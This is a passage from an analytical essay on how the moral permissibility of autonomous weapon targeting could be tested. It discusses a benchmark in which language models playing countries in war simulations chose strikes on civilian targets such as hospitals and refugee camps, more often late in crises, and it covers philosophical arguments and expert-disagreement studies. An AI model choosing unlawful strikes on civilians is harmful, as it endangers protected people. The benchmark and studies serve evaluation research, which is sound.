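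Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe a limit that applies even to the clear rules. The logician Arthur Prior held that complete descriptions of the situation and of the moral rules would determine a person's obligation, but nobody can obtain such descriptions. They conclude that engineers can only build a system that applies moral rules for a restricted domain, and that there will probably always be cases outside that domain where it fails. For example, the drone's rules might cover every hospital on its map but not a school bus that medics had turned into a ward that morning.

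### A benchmark based on the law

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) applied legal norms to the targets that language models choose. Armed forces are considering such models for planning and advice, not for use inside weapons, but the paper's benchmark tests whether anyone can grade targeting decisions without a panel of judges.

Each simulation is a crisis of fourteen turns that starts when an invented country, Oceana, attacks its neighbour. One language model plays all six countries. On each turn, each country can send messages and take up to three actions from a menu of thirty. Half of these actions are strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran ninety simulations, thirty with each of three models, set in the South China Sea, Eastern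 Europe and the Middle East.

Two of the four metrics count strikes. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation, and the dual-use target rate is the same average for dual-use targets. The other two metrics use a casualty value that Drinkall assigned to each dual-use and civilian target. One averages this value over all strikes on those targets, and the other averages the value of the worst strike in each simulation.

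| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Turns 10–14 with a civilian strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 16.0% |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.7% |

The breach rates of 16.7 to 66.7 per cent are for whole crises, and a single civilian strike puts a crisis in breach. Six countries taking three actions on each of fourteen turns can take 252 actions per crisis, and LLaMA's average of 3.47 is about 1.4 per cent of that maximum. But the violations were clear, because the menu described the refugee-camp option as causing "extensive civilian harm" and the models did not have to interpret a blurred sensor image. Nobody has to ask a commander or a voter whether that choice was a fault, which is the strongest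 argument for using the law as the standard.

Strikes on civilian targets also became more common as the crises went on, occurring in 2.5 per cent of the first four turns and 25.3 per cent of the last five across the three models. Testing the models on single written cases would not have shown this increase. Drinkall argues that it is not enough to give models plainly unlawful orders and count refusals, as Mavi and colleagues did earlier. A model that refuses an order to bomb a school on the first turn might still choose the school as a target on the twelfth.

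### Where the benchmark stops

The harm metrics are less convincing. To set a casualty value for each type of target, Drinkall searched a database of armed conflicts for events from 2015 to 2024 and averaged the deaths in the three deadliest that clearly involved that type. For hospitals, the death tolls were 471, 100 and 60, which gives a value of 210. Without the deadliest event, the value would be 80. Every hospital in the simulation has the same value, whether it is a village clinic or a city's main medical centre. The labels are also inconsistent. The main text lists a commercial airport at 64 and a refugee camp at 86, while the appendix gives 64 to the refugee camp and 86 to a school. Drinkall presents the values as a way to compare models, not as forecasts.

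Averaging expected deaths across strikes can give odd results even for comparing models. A model that strikes only a hospital, with 210 expected deaths, has an average of 210. If it also strikes twenty bridges, with 5 expected deaths each, the total rises to 310 but the average falls to about 15. The worst-strike metric avoids this problem because it is 210 in both cases.

A more basic gap is that the benchmark records how much harm a model accepts but assigns no value to the expected military advantage, so it can't be used to distinguish excessive harm from harm that the law allows. It also assigns no casualty value to strikes on military targets. The six trucks beside the hospital are a military target, so if a model bombed them and killed forty patients, the benchmark would record no civilian harm. The benchmark can detect an attack on the hospital itself, which the law clearly forbids,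 but it can't represent the strike on the trucks, which is what makes the drone's task difficult.

Drinkall acknowledges that the paper does not test models against "objectively correct responses" and offers no baseline for acceptable behaviour. Drinkall suggests comparing the models with human decision-makers in future work, which would bring back the kind of reference judgement that this view was supposed to replace. Drinkall also had the models write out their reasons but left analysing them for later. The benchmark therefore applies its legal standard only to outward behaviour, so Arnold and Scheutz's worry about bad reasoning remains.

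Drinkall acknowledges that the setting may have encouraged violence, because half the options were strikes. The models were also playing characters, and Oceana's profile describes a country prepared to escalate and absorb an international backlash. All three models are now out of date, so their breach rates are a poor guide to those of current models. *WARBENCH* (2026), a later benchmark, also tests leading commercial models for blind spots about international law.

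### Does human judgement come back in?

Critics can reply that this view still relies on human judgement and only hides it. Diplomats wrote the treaties, lawyers interpret them, and engineers turn the interpretations into conditions that a program can evaluate. Drinkall had to make such choices too, for example by classing a weapons factory as a military target, so that the deaths of its civilian workers don't count in the benchmark. Someone else could have applied the same legal rule and counted those deaths.

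The reply is correct, but it matters less for some norms than for others. When states agreed not to attack purely civilian objects, they made a moral judgement in advance, in general terms and in public. Because they didn't know which side the rule would favour in a particular case, their judgement is less prone to the bias towards one's own side that distorts the answers of soldiers and voters. People who think a program misapplies the rule can also argue from its text. Testers who use this rule still rely on human judgement, but it is better judgement than they would get by asking ten officers about one convoy.

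The states that agreed on the word "excessive" left most of the judgement for later. No earlier agreement settles whether four patients are too many for six trucks, so whoever decides is acting as a reference judge, just like a member of a panel. Lawyers usually turn to the reasonable commander standard here, so for proportionality, the appeal to law brings back that standard's problems.

Armed forces could try to avoid this by stating more precise norms. Drinkall cites reports that in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American strikes expected to kill more than about 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the reported figure was 35. These numbers were military policy, not law, and they determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was permissible. A force could go further and publish a table of how many expected deaths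 it accepts for each type of target. Software could follow the table exactly, and testers could verify that it did. Aid organisations and other governments could also object to the figures before anyone fired, which they can't do with an officer's intuition. But the enemy could also read the table and park its vehicles near enough civilians to exceed the limit.

Even a complete and precise code would be a standard of lawfulness, so it would permit an aggressor's lawful strikes. Testers who think those strikes are wrong could add a norm against killing in an unjust war, but that norm would have to come from someone's moral view, which the testers would need a reason to trust.

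## The view that permissibility cannot be validated at all

Whether testers use officers, voters or treaties as their standard, they still need a reason to trust someone's moral judgement. Some philosophers offer arguments that seem to rule out any such reason. One is that moral questions have no known correct answers against which to score a machine. Another is that software cannot have moral judgement or act for moral reasons. People often treat these as a single argument, but someone can consistently accept one and reject the other.

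### The argument that there is no ground truth

Machine-learning researchers compare a program's output with the correct answers, which they call the ground truth. For a program that sorts photographs, the ground truth is what the photographs show, though the labels can be wrong. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) cites an estimate that some of the most widely used datasets contain 3.3 per cent labelling errors on average. Researchers could make that estimate because someone can look at a picture labelled "cat" and see a fox, but nobody can see in the same way that "permitted" is the wrong label for the strike on the six trucks.

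LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. LaCroix makes a related case in a paper on moral dilemmas, and the shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark can measure how ethical a system is only if its cases have correct answers and the testers know them.
2. Nobody has established that moral questions have such answers, and many of the cases in use are dilemmas, which philosophers design to have no agreed answer.
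3. A high score therefore shows only that the system conforms to its labels.

Both papers use the example of the Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose who should die in hypothetical crashes of driverless cars. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix 2022), the game had collected nearly 40 million data points by the time its designers published the results. One designer described the aim as purely descriptive, but a month after publication three of them proposed automating ethical decisions by "aggregating people's opinions on ethical dilemmas". LaCroix and Luccioni object that this derives what a machine ought to do from what people say they would do. Likewise, if seven officers out of ten approve the strike on the trucks, testers have learned about the officers' opinions, which doesn't establish that the strike is permissible.

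LaCroix adds that treating a dilemma as a test question mistakes its purpose. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. Most people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push, although one person dies either way. Philosophers compare the cases to work out why the reactions differ. A military pair might contrast bombing the trucks, knowing the blast will kill four patients, with bombing the ward so that its rubble blocks the trucks' way out, killing the same four.

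This supports a narrower conclusion than LaCroix draws. Such pairs are useful partly because many people feel fairly sure about each case and struggle only to say what distinguishes them. Many test cases also aren't dilemmas. The point about dilemmas wouldn't apply to a benchmark that left out every case on which thoughtful people are torn.

The claim that an ethics benchmark is impossible therefore depends on the more general doubt about moral truth. LaCroix and Luccioni leave open whether there are moral facts. They argue that if there are none, a benchmark has no ground truth, and that if there are some, it still fails because no test set can cover every situation a machine might meet. Both parts of this argument have gaps.

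### What agreement would prove

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes a moral claim true, and the significance of a match between a permissibility score and a human panel's judgement depends on the answer.

According to moral realism, there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. The strike on the trucks was permissible or impermissible before anyone judged it, and even a unanimous panel could be wrong. Agreement with the panel is then evidence that a verdict is correct, and its strength depends on how reliable the panel's members are. Suppose nine officers judge the strike independently and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right about such cases. The majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 27 per cent of the time, and a larger panel will be right even less often. Researchers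 can measure how reliable radiologists are because a biopsy later shows whether there was a tumour. No later test shows whether a strike was permissible, so testers have to argue for the officers' reliability in another way, for example from their record on undisputed cases.

A different account makes moral truth depend on judges. A strike is permissible if suitable judges would accept it, where "suitable" means something like well informed, impartial and unhurried. The law's reasonable commander standard works similarly. If a panel met this description, its agreement would come close to proof, because there would be no further moral fact for it to miss. Real panels only approximate it, but testers can check some of the criteria, such as whether the judges knew that the ward depends on the generator beside the trucks, and whether their verdicts change when the two armies swap flags. If "suitable"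 also means giving civilian lives the right weight, testers face the same circularity as when they select officers for good moral judgement. Suitable judges might also disagree, as reasonable commanders can, and the strike would then have no single correct label.

On this account, moral truth depends on what suitable judges would accept, so moral questions can have correct answers that aren't independent of judges. LaCroix and Luccioni's argument leaves out this possibility. They define realism as the view that moral truth is independent of us, and infer that there is no ground truth if realism is false. Even if there are correct answers of this kind, testers would still have to show that they know them.

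Other philosophers think that moral claims don't report anything. On this account, calling the strike wrong expresses an attitude towards it, much as booing does, and is neither true nor false. A match with the panel then shows that the software's outputs fit those people's attitudes, and there is nothing further for the outputs to be right about. Testers can still criticise an attitude that rests on a mistake, such as approval from an officer who thought the ward was empty. (Error theorists hold a bleaker view. They think moral claims do try to report facts, but that there are no such facts, so the label "wrong" is false however many officers endorse it.)

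If moral claims express attitudes, the practical question is whose attitudes the software should fit. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend asking this whichever view of ethics is true. They suggest that developers talk about values instead of ethics, because values obviously belong to someone and developers then have to say whose they are. They also note that buyers may prefer a driverless car that always protects its passengers to a more ethical one. Similarly, the customer for a military drone is an armed force, not the patients in the hospital, and it may prefer software that protects its own troops.

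LaCroix accepts the reply that, if there are no moral facts, survey data are the closest thing to a measure of ethics that anyone can have, but calls it beside the point because researchers often present facts about opinion as facts about ethics. Much of the objection is therefore about how results are labelled. Under any of these accounts, a test can support a developer's claim of "91 per cent agreement with forty Norwegian officers", but "91 per cent ethical" is a much stronger claim.

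### Verdicts firm enough to test against

Testers can reject some software without deciding which account of morality is right, and in those cases uncertainty about the question does not excuse a developer. Suppose the drone's program permits bombing a school full of children with nothing of military value nearby. Realists can be surer that this is wrong than they are of any theory about moral facts. No judge who approved it would count as suitable. People who think moral claims express attitudes will condemn it as strongly as anyone else, and even an error theorist would presumably not want such a drone operating near their home.

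Cases like this can show that a program is bad, but passing them is weak evidence that it is good, because a program that never fires would pass them all. The test set therefore also needs clearly permissible strikes, which are harder to find. Many people would accept an attack on ammunition trucks in an empty desert by a country defending itself against invasion, but pacifists would not, and neither would people who object to any machine deciding to kill. Clear cases also don't show where the boundary lies. One program might accept the death of one patient per truck and another the deaths of twenty. Both would score 100 per cent by ruling out bombing the school and allowing bombing the trucks in the desert, even though they give different answers about the convoy beside the hospital.

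To get from clear cases to harder ones, moral philosophers start with general principles and judgements about cases, look for conflicts between them, and revise whichever seems less secure until they fit together. John Rawls called the intended result reflective equilibrium. Suppose a panel permits the strike on the trucks when it would kill four foreign patients, but refuses the same strike when the four patients are citizens of the panel's own country. Its members also believe that nationality makes no difference to what a patient's life is worth or to the protection it deserves. They can't keep all three positions. If they decide that both strikes are impermissible, the label on the first strike changes, and a program that permitted it is now wrong even though its code is the same. They might instead decide that their principle was too simple, because a state owes its own citizens special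 protection.

This answers part of the complaint that labels merely record opinions, since the labels that survive reflect considered judgement. It also means that a mismatch doesn't automatically count against the software. The judges would at first have thought a program wrong to refuse the first strike, but by the end they would have agreed with it. A machine could therefore do better than its judges' first reactions and get credit for it.

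But judgements can be consistent and still be mistaken. One panel might settle on giving every life equal weight, and another on consistently giving its own soldiers ten times the weight of foreign civilians. If moral realism is true, at most one of them is right, and we can't tell which from their consistency. The method looks better if moral truth depends on suitable judges, because working through such conflicts is part of what makes a judge suitable. Even then, both panels could complete the process and label the convoy differently.

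LaCroix and Luccioni also raise what they call the long tail problem, which firm verdicts don't remove. Rare situations are hard to include in training or test data, but a machine that operates for long enough will meet some of them. A program might pass every test with a marked school and then fail to recognize children sheltering in a bus depot. This is a good reason not to extend a score beyond the conditions of the test, but it doesn't show that the score is meaningless within them. The problem applies just as much to a program that detects pedestrians, whose answers certainly have a ground truth. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that moral mistakes are more serious than those of a chess program, which only loses a game when it meets an unfamiliar position. That would justify more testing and a narrower area of use for the drone, but it doesn't show that an ethics benchmark is impossible.

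### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

The argument about the machine has a well-known statement in a 2015 paper by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better sensors or faster computers could not remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) reconstructs part of it in three steps:

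1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Autonomous weapons therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues rely on philosophers such as John McDowell for the second premise. McDowell held that anyone who applied even a very subtle moral code mechanically would eventually get an answer that seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. For example, saving soldiers' lives usually counts in favour of a strike, but perhaps not if those soldiers are on their way to massacre a village. Madock (2024) notes in *Robot warfare* that Purves and colleagues also find support among philosophers who emphasise duties, consequences or virtues, all of whom leave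 room for judgement in applying their principles.

Purves and colleagues leave open what a machine would need in addition to rules. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to reach reflective equilibrium, and they think a programmed machine can have none of these. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, similarly concludes that the restrictions of their coding prevent autonomous weapons from being full ethical agents.

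Philosophical Disquisitions replies that the first premise overlooks machine learning. Engineers can give a program thousands of example cases and a statistical method for finding patterns in them, and the program can then judge new cases without anyone writing down a moral principle. This reply has become stronger since 2015, because the language model whose moral explanations people preferred to those of students had no exhaustive list of moral rules to consult. If people acquire moral judgement from examples and can't fully articulate it, that is a reason to expect machine learning to work better than rules.

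The reply shows that a machine doesn't need a written code to produce moral verdicts. Purves and colleagues could still say that producing verdicts doesn't amount to exercising judgement, because the program lacks consciousness or practical wisdom. The reply also makes the training labels more important, since a program that learns from a thousand officers' verdicts takes its standard from those officers, and testers again need a reason to trust them. Nobody wrote down the pattern the program learned, so testers can't read it to check whether the program learned to protect hospitals or to avoid large white buildings.

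Even if all three steps are correct, they don't show that nobody can validate the drone's outputs. A smoke alarm doesn't understand fire, but anyone can test whether it sounds when there is smoke. To conclude from the drone's lack of moral judgement that nobody can check its verdicts, a sceptic must also assume that people can check a moral verdict only if whatever produced it has moral judgement. Purves and colleagues don't argue for this assumption, and McDowell's reasoning counts against it. His point depends on someone noticing that the mechanical answer is wrong, which requires that people with good judgement can assess outputs one at a time.

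Purves and colleagues also distinguish empirical, moral and practical mistakes, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions lists. The drone makes an empirical mistake if it fails to detect the patients, a moral mistake if it detects forty patients and approves killing them to destroy six empty trucks, and a practical mistake if it makes a sound decision but releases the bomb ten seconds late, just as an ambulance arrives. Purves and colleagues concede that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers. In the blog's example, a soldier with sound moral judgement selects morally inappropriate targets 20 per cent of the time because of slow reactions and poor information, while a weapon without moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. Anyone who finds this comparison meaningful accepts that someone can tell which targets were inappropriate.

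If moral judgement is uncodifiable, however, that limits what a test can establish. Stated norms could not replace human judges, because every list of norms would eventually give a wrong answer that only a judge could spot. Testers also could not infer the right answer for the next case from a formula that fitted the previous five hundred.

There is also a proof that some machines must fail at some moral tasks, though for a different reason. In a thought experiment by Englert and colleagues, an engineer has delivered control software for a railway switch, and a robot has to decide whether to detain the engineer. The robot should do so if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and should let the engineer go if it never could. The robot has the full source code, which determines the right choice, but no algorithm can make the right choice for every possible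 piece of software. The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

So a moral question can have a correct answer even if no algorithm can be relied on to find it. Englert and colleagues add that the same result, applied to the robot's own software, supports the suspicion that the moral behaviour of AI may be hard to predict or verify. No general procedure could determine, for every possible targeting program, whether it will ever approve a forbidden strike. Engineers can still check particular programs, especially if they avoid features that are hard to analyse, such as open-ended loops. The result therefore limits verification much more than it limits human judgement of a strike that the drone has proposed.

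### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues have another argument, which they think works even if someone does manage to codify morality:

1. In war, whoever decides to kill should act for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot act for the right reasons, because it cannot act for reasons at all.
3. There is therefore a moral objection to letting an autonomous weapon decide to kill, however good its decisions are.

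Purves and colleagues support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers, whom Madock describes. The Racist Soldier fights in a just war and obeys all its rules, but kills enemy troops out of racial hatred. The Sociopathic Soldier is unmoved by killing. Most people would object to sending either to war, and Purves and colleagues think a drone resembles the sociopath. The second premise rests on the view that acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. Purves and colleagues consider the objection strong, but accept that large enough benefits could outweigh it.

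Purves and colleagues' argument against autonomous weapons doesn't support scepticism about validation. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024), they think deployment would be wrong even if the weapons' moral decisions were "just as good" as people's. That comparison makes sense only if decisions can be better or worse regardless of what made them.

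*Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) objects that the argument confuses what makes an agent good with what makes an act good. A reader can despise the Racist Soldier and still think each shot was permissible. Readers may also be uneasy partly because a soldier full of hatred seems likely to break the rules eventually, even though the example stipulates that this one hasn't. A drone has no hatred that could lead it to break them.

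Two of the philosophers who first raised the objection have since acknowledged another weakness in it. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, notes that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. Young's *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* similarly argues that troops' reasons for acting can't alone justify preferring them to machines unless the troops are ideal.

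Madock tries to refute the argument with an imaginary war in which only robots fight, in an area without civilians, and every nation has agreed to respect the outcome. Madock thinks this war must be permissible because nobody suffers or dies, even though the robots don't act for the right reasons. The example is weaker than it seems, because Purves and colleagues object to machines that make decisions about life and death, and the robots in this war make none. It does support Madock's broader claim that preventing death and suffering matters more than the attacker's state of mind, but someone can accept that claim and still think the state of mind matters when an attack would kill people.

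Skerker and colleagues now prefer a different explanation of what is wrong with the drone. They suggest that soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a human life. On this view, a truck driver has accepted the risk of being killed by an enemy pilot but not by a machine. Like the argument about reasons, this counts against every strike in which a drone chooses to kill a soldier, so it can't help testers distinguish between such strikes.

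If permissibility depends partly on who or what makes the decision, a panel that labels a pilot's attack "permitted" has not judged whether a drone may do the same thing. To get a verdict on the whole act, testers would have to tell the panel that a machine will choose the target. They could leave out the attacker if they wanted a verdict only on the harm, the target and the military advantage, but their score would then cover only part of what makes a strike permissible.

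## Do human judges agree enough to serve as a standard?

A panel's verdict can serve as a reference judgement only if another panel of the same kind would reach roughly the same verdict. If ten officers approve the strike on the trucks and the next ten reject it, software that matched the first ten did well only because of which officers were chosen. Two experiments, both involving the public policy scholar Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, have measured how closely people agree about the proportionality of attacks.

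### Putting a number on "excessive"

In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) asked academics, officers and members of the public how many civilian deaths an attack could justify. Nobody can look up the correct number, so the researchers examined how closely respondents agreed about the same attack (convergence), whether they accepted more deaths when the target was more valuable (sensitivity), and whether their answers stayed the same when irrelevant details, such as the order of the questions, changed (resistance to bias). The researchers treat convergence as necessary for reliable judgement but not sufficient, because experts can agree on a wrong answer.

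A report in Hebrew by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, describes the experiment in more detail. The 289 academics came from 11 countries and had published on the law or ethics of war. About 70 per cent considered themselves qualified to join an official inquiry. The 234 officers were American and Israeli and had served for an average of 17 years. Of these officers, 62 per cent had combat experience. The 960 lay people were a broadly representative sample of Americans.

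All participants read two cases from an invented war. Country B has invaded country A without justification, to annex a large part of it, and both sides have suffered heavy losses. In one case, A can bomb B's military headquarters, which would considerably weaken B's ability to run the war. In the other, A can bomb one of B's three small airbases, which would make it harder for B to launch air attacks in the area. Both targets are next to a densely populated district, and the opportunity to strike will probably be gone tomorrow. The text also said that no less deadly attack would bring the same advantage. Participants therefore had no reason to disagree about whose cause was just or whether a less deadly attack would be enough.

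The researchers first asked whether the target was a legitimate one, leaving civilian deaths aside. For the headquarters, 97 per cent of officers, 91 per cent of academics and 74 per cent of the public said yes. Only these people went on to the question about deaths, which had four possible answers:

- The attack is permissible only if it puts no civilian lives at risk.
- It is permissible at almost any cost in civilian lives.
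- It is permissible if it kills no more than a certain number of civilians, which the participant fills in.
- The participant has no reasoned answer.

Some participants read that the attack would kill about 30 civilians and said whether it was permissible before giving a limit of their own. Psychologists call such a number an anchor because people's estimates tend to move towards a figure they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The researchers also varied the order of the two cases and whether the attack was in the past or the future.

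### How far apart the answers were

Most participants never named a number. The table shows how many did, and what they said.

| Target | Judges | Number who named a limit | Median limit (civilian deaths) | Middle half of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Academics | 66 | 125 | 50 to 500 |
| Headquarters | Officers | 99 | 50 | 30 to 200 |
| Headquarters | Public | 196 | 47.5 | 10 to 100 |
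| Airbase | Academics | 69 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Airbase | Officers | 99 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Airbase | Public | 160 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, is a convenient measure of disagreement because a few extreme answers don't affect it. Such answers raised the officers' mean limit for the headquarters to 11,448. The academics' limits for the headquarters had an interquartile range of 450 deaths, or 3.6 times their median. Even the 40th and 60th percentiles of their answers were 100 deaths apart.

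The officers' interquartile range is 170 in the Hebrew table, which lists quartiles of 30 and 200, but 183 in a chart in the same report and in the English summary in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019). Both figures are more than three times the officers' median of 50, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

The table probably understates the disagreement, because it leaves out everyone who would accept no civilian deaths and everyone who would accept almost any number. It also leaves out the people who said they had no reasoned answer. Fewer than a quarter of the academics named a limit for the headquarters, although most had said they could serve on an official inquiry. Members of an inquiry into a real strike can judge whether the deaths expected from it were excessive without setting a general limit. But testers who wanted to know where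 the boundary lies would need such a limit, and most of their panel would not name one.

Nationality explains some of the spread. For the headquarters, the interquartile range was 950 among American officers and 83 among Israeli officers. Among academics, it was 935 for Americans and 115 for everyone else. Americans also set higher limits. The officers' median of 50 therefore combines answers from two armies that apply the same legal rule quite differently. A panel's verdict on the headquarters could depend on which army its officers came from.

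Statman and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is psychological. People become less sensitive to differences between numbers as the numbers grow, so answers will vary more in a group that thinks in hundreds of deaths than in one that thinks in dozens. To allow for this, they divided each group's range by its median and treated a ratio of 1 as the most that reliable judges should show. None of the four national groups met this standard for either target. The lowest and highest ratios were both for the headquarters, at 1.15 for the non-American academics and 5.43 for the American officers. Larger numbers therefore can't fully explain the American officers' disagreement.

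The researchers looked for other explanations and found little. Philosophers, lawyers and political scientists gave similar answers, and so did officers with and without combat experience. These results don't support recruiting only combat veterans as a way to solve the problem.

### Direction and bias

The experts did agree on some things. They were less likely than the public to choose either extreme answer, which suggests they understood that proportionality means weighing one thing against another. Both academics and officers also tended to accept more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, while the public on average did not. The researchers compared each person's answers for the two targets, so this can be true of the officers even though their median was 50 for both.

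The evidence of bias is weaker than the Hebrew report suggests. The report says that the figure of 30 influenced academics and the public, and that the order of the cases influenced academics. But in the statistical table in its appendix, the figure has no significant effect on any group, and the order effect is significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent. The analysis covered 82 academics, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. The same applies to the 123 officers, who showed no significant bias.

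Other evidence also suggests that professional experience protects people from some biases. Van Aaken and Sarel (2022), in *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, found that the wording of constitutional cases had very little effect on how administrative judges applied a proportionality test. But people who resist bias can still disagree widely, as the officers in the headquarters case did. They seem to have ignored the irrelevant details, and presumably disagreed because they differed over the relevant ones.

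### Hawks, centrists and doves

Experts differ over politics, among other things. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) asked 331 Israeli legal experts to judge a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. Half were lawyers in public or private practice and half were law graduates studying for a master's degree. Each read one of sixteen versions of the plan, which combined four goals, from punishing a past attack to preventing a severe one by killing senior operatives, with four levels of risk to people's rights. At the highest level of risk, the targets were in a car in a city, and the text didn't mention whether soldiers could arrest them instead. At the lowest, the targets were on a motorcycle outside the city, and arrest was impossible.

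The experts also placed themselves on a political scale, which in Israel mainly reflects views on the Arab-Israeli conflict. Hawks judged a plan proportionate 90.9 per cent of the time, centrists 78.1 per cent and doves 52.1 per cent, after adjustment for differences in the versions and in the experts' age, gender and religiosity. These figures exclude the few experts at the two extremes of the scale.

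Software that exactly reproduced the verdicts of a hawkish panel would approve 91 per cent of these plans. Doves approved 52 per cent, so of every 100 plans, the software would permit at least 39 that a typical dove would reject. If the testers had recruited doves instead, they would have called the same software dangerously permissive.

The link with politics is a correlation, because the researchers couldn't assign people hawkish views. The experts were also judging their own country's conduct in a conflict that divides its politics, and they might have agreed more about a war between two hypothetical countries. However, testers who want to know how a drone should behave in a real war will often face the same problem.

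Hawks and doves started from different levels of approval, but the facts shifted both groups by similar amounts. Both approved more plans when the goal was prevention instead of punishment (up 20 percentage points overall) and when the car was outside the city (up nearly 24). Other facts seemed to make little difference to anyone. Telling the experts that the attack they would prevent was severe changed approval by about one point, although severity is central to military advantage.

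The researchers asked each expert whether the expected harm was in proportion to the advantage, which is the test in humanitarian law. They also asked whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would achieve it and whether it did so with the least possible harm to rights. Israel's Supreme Court had required all four in a 2006 ruling on such killings. The experts approved about three-quarters of the plans on proportion alone, but only about half on all four questions. Testers could therefore get two different reference judgements from the same answers, depending on which legal test they thought the software should apply.

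### What the disagreement does to a test

Suppose the drone's software predicts that attacking the headquarters would kill 80 civilians, and returns "permitted". That answer is right if testers use the academics' median limit of 125 as the standard, but wrong if they use the officers' median of 50. Each group is also divided. Of those who named a limit, between a quarter and a half of the academics would reject the strike, and a similar share of the officers would accept it.

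Disagreement also limits how well any score can do, however good it is. Imagine that testers ask people to rate the acceptability of several hundred strikes from 0 to 100. Part of the variation in the ratings comes from features of the strikes that all the judges respond to alike. The rest comes from individual judges, for example because one officer is unusually lenient about attacks at night. The share that the judges have in common is their reliability, and the best correlation that anyone can expect between a score and a single judge is

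√(reliability of the score × reliability of the judges).

A perfectly stable score has a reliability of 1. If the judges' reliability is 0.49, the highest correlation to expect is √0.49, or 0.70. The score could track everything the judges have in common and still look mediocre, because it can't predict one officer's views about the night. Conversely, a developer who reported a correlation of 0.90 with single judges like these would probably have been lucky or have tuned the software to the test cases. (The figure of 0.49 is only an illustration. In both experiments each person judged just one or two cases, which is too few to work out the reliability of ratings across many strikes.)

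Averaging the ratings of several judges raises the limit, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. With ten judges, a standard formula gives the average a reliability of (10 × 0.49) / (1 + 9 × 0.49), or about 0.91, which allows a correlation of up to 0.95. But a larger panel can't remove a tendency that all its members share. A panel of ten hawks and a panel of ten doves would each produce a very reliable average, but the two averages would differ.

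Correlation also can't show where the limit on deaths should be. If American officers accepted twice as many deaths as Israeli officers for every target, the two groups' limits would correlate perfectly, but the groups would give opposite verdicts on every strike whose expected deaths fell between those limits. Testers of software that returns "permitted" or "not permitted" therefore have to compare verdicts as well.

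Counting matching verdicts has a different problem, because some verdicts match by chance. If the software and a judge each reject 85 out of 100 strikes and agree on 90, many of those matches would be expected even if their verdicts were unrelated.

| | Judge permits | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Software permits** | 10 | 5 |
| **Software rejects** | 5 | 80 |

Two parties who each rejected 85 per cent of strikes at random would both reject a strike 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25 per cent of the time, and both permit it 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25 per cent of the time. They would agree on 74.5 per cent of strikes without looking at any of them. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the software has filled:

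κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what a program that always refuses would get. If the software and the judge had each rejected only half of the strikes, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent, and the same 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

The most worrying figure in the table, which even kappa does not show, is that the judge thought 5 of the 15 strikes the software permitted were impermissible. If the judge is right, a third of the attacks the drone carries out are wrong, although the developer can truthfully advertise 90 per cent agreement. Kappa treats wrongly permitted and wrongly refused strikes as equally serious, so testers should report the two separately.

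Whether 0.61 is a good result depends partly on how well the judges agree with one another. If agreement between two officers is only 0.40, software whose agreement with each of them is 0.61 may be capturing what their judgements have in common. But if the officers share a bias, the software may have captured that too.

### Could better questions bring judges together?

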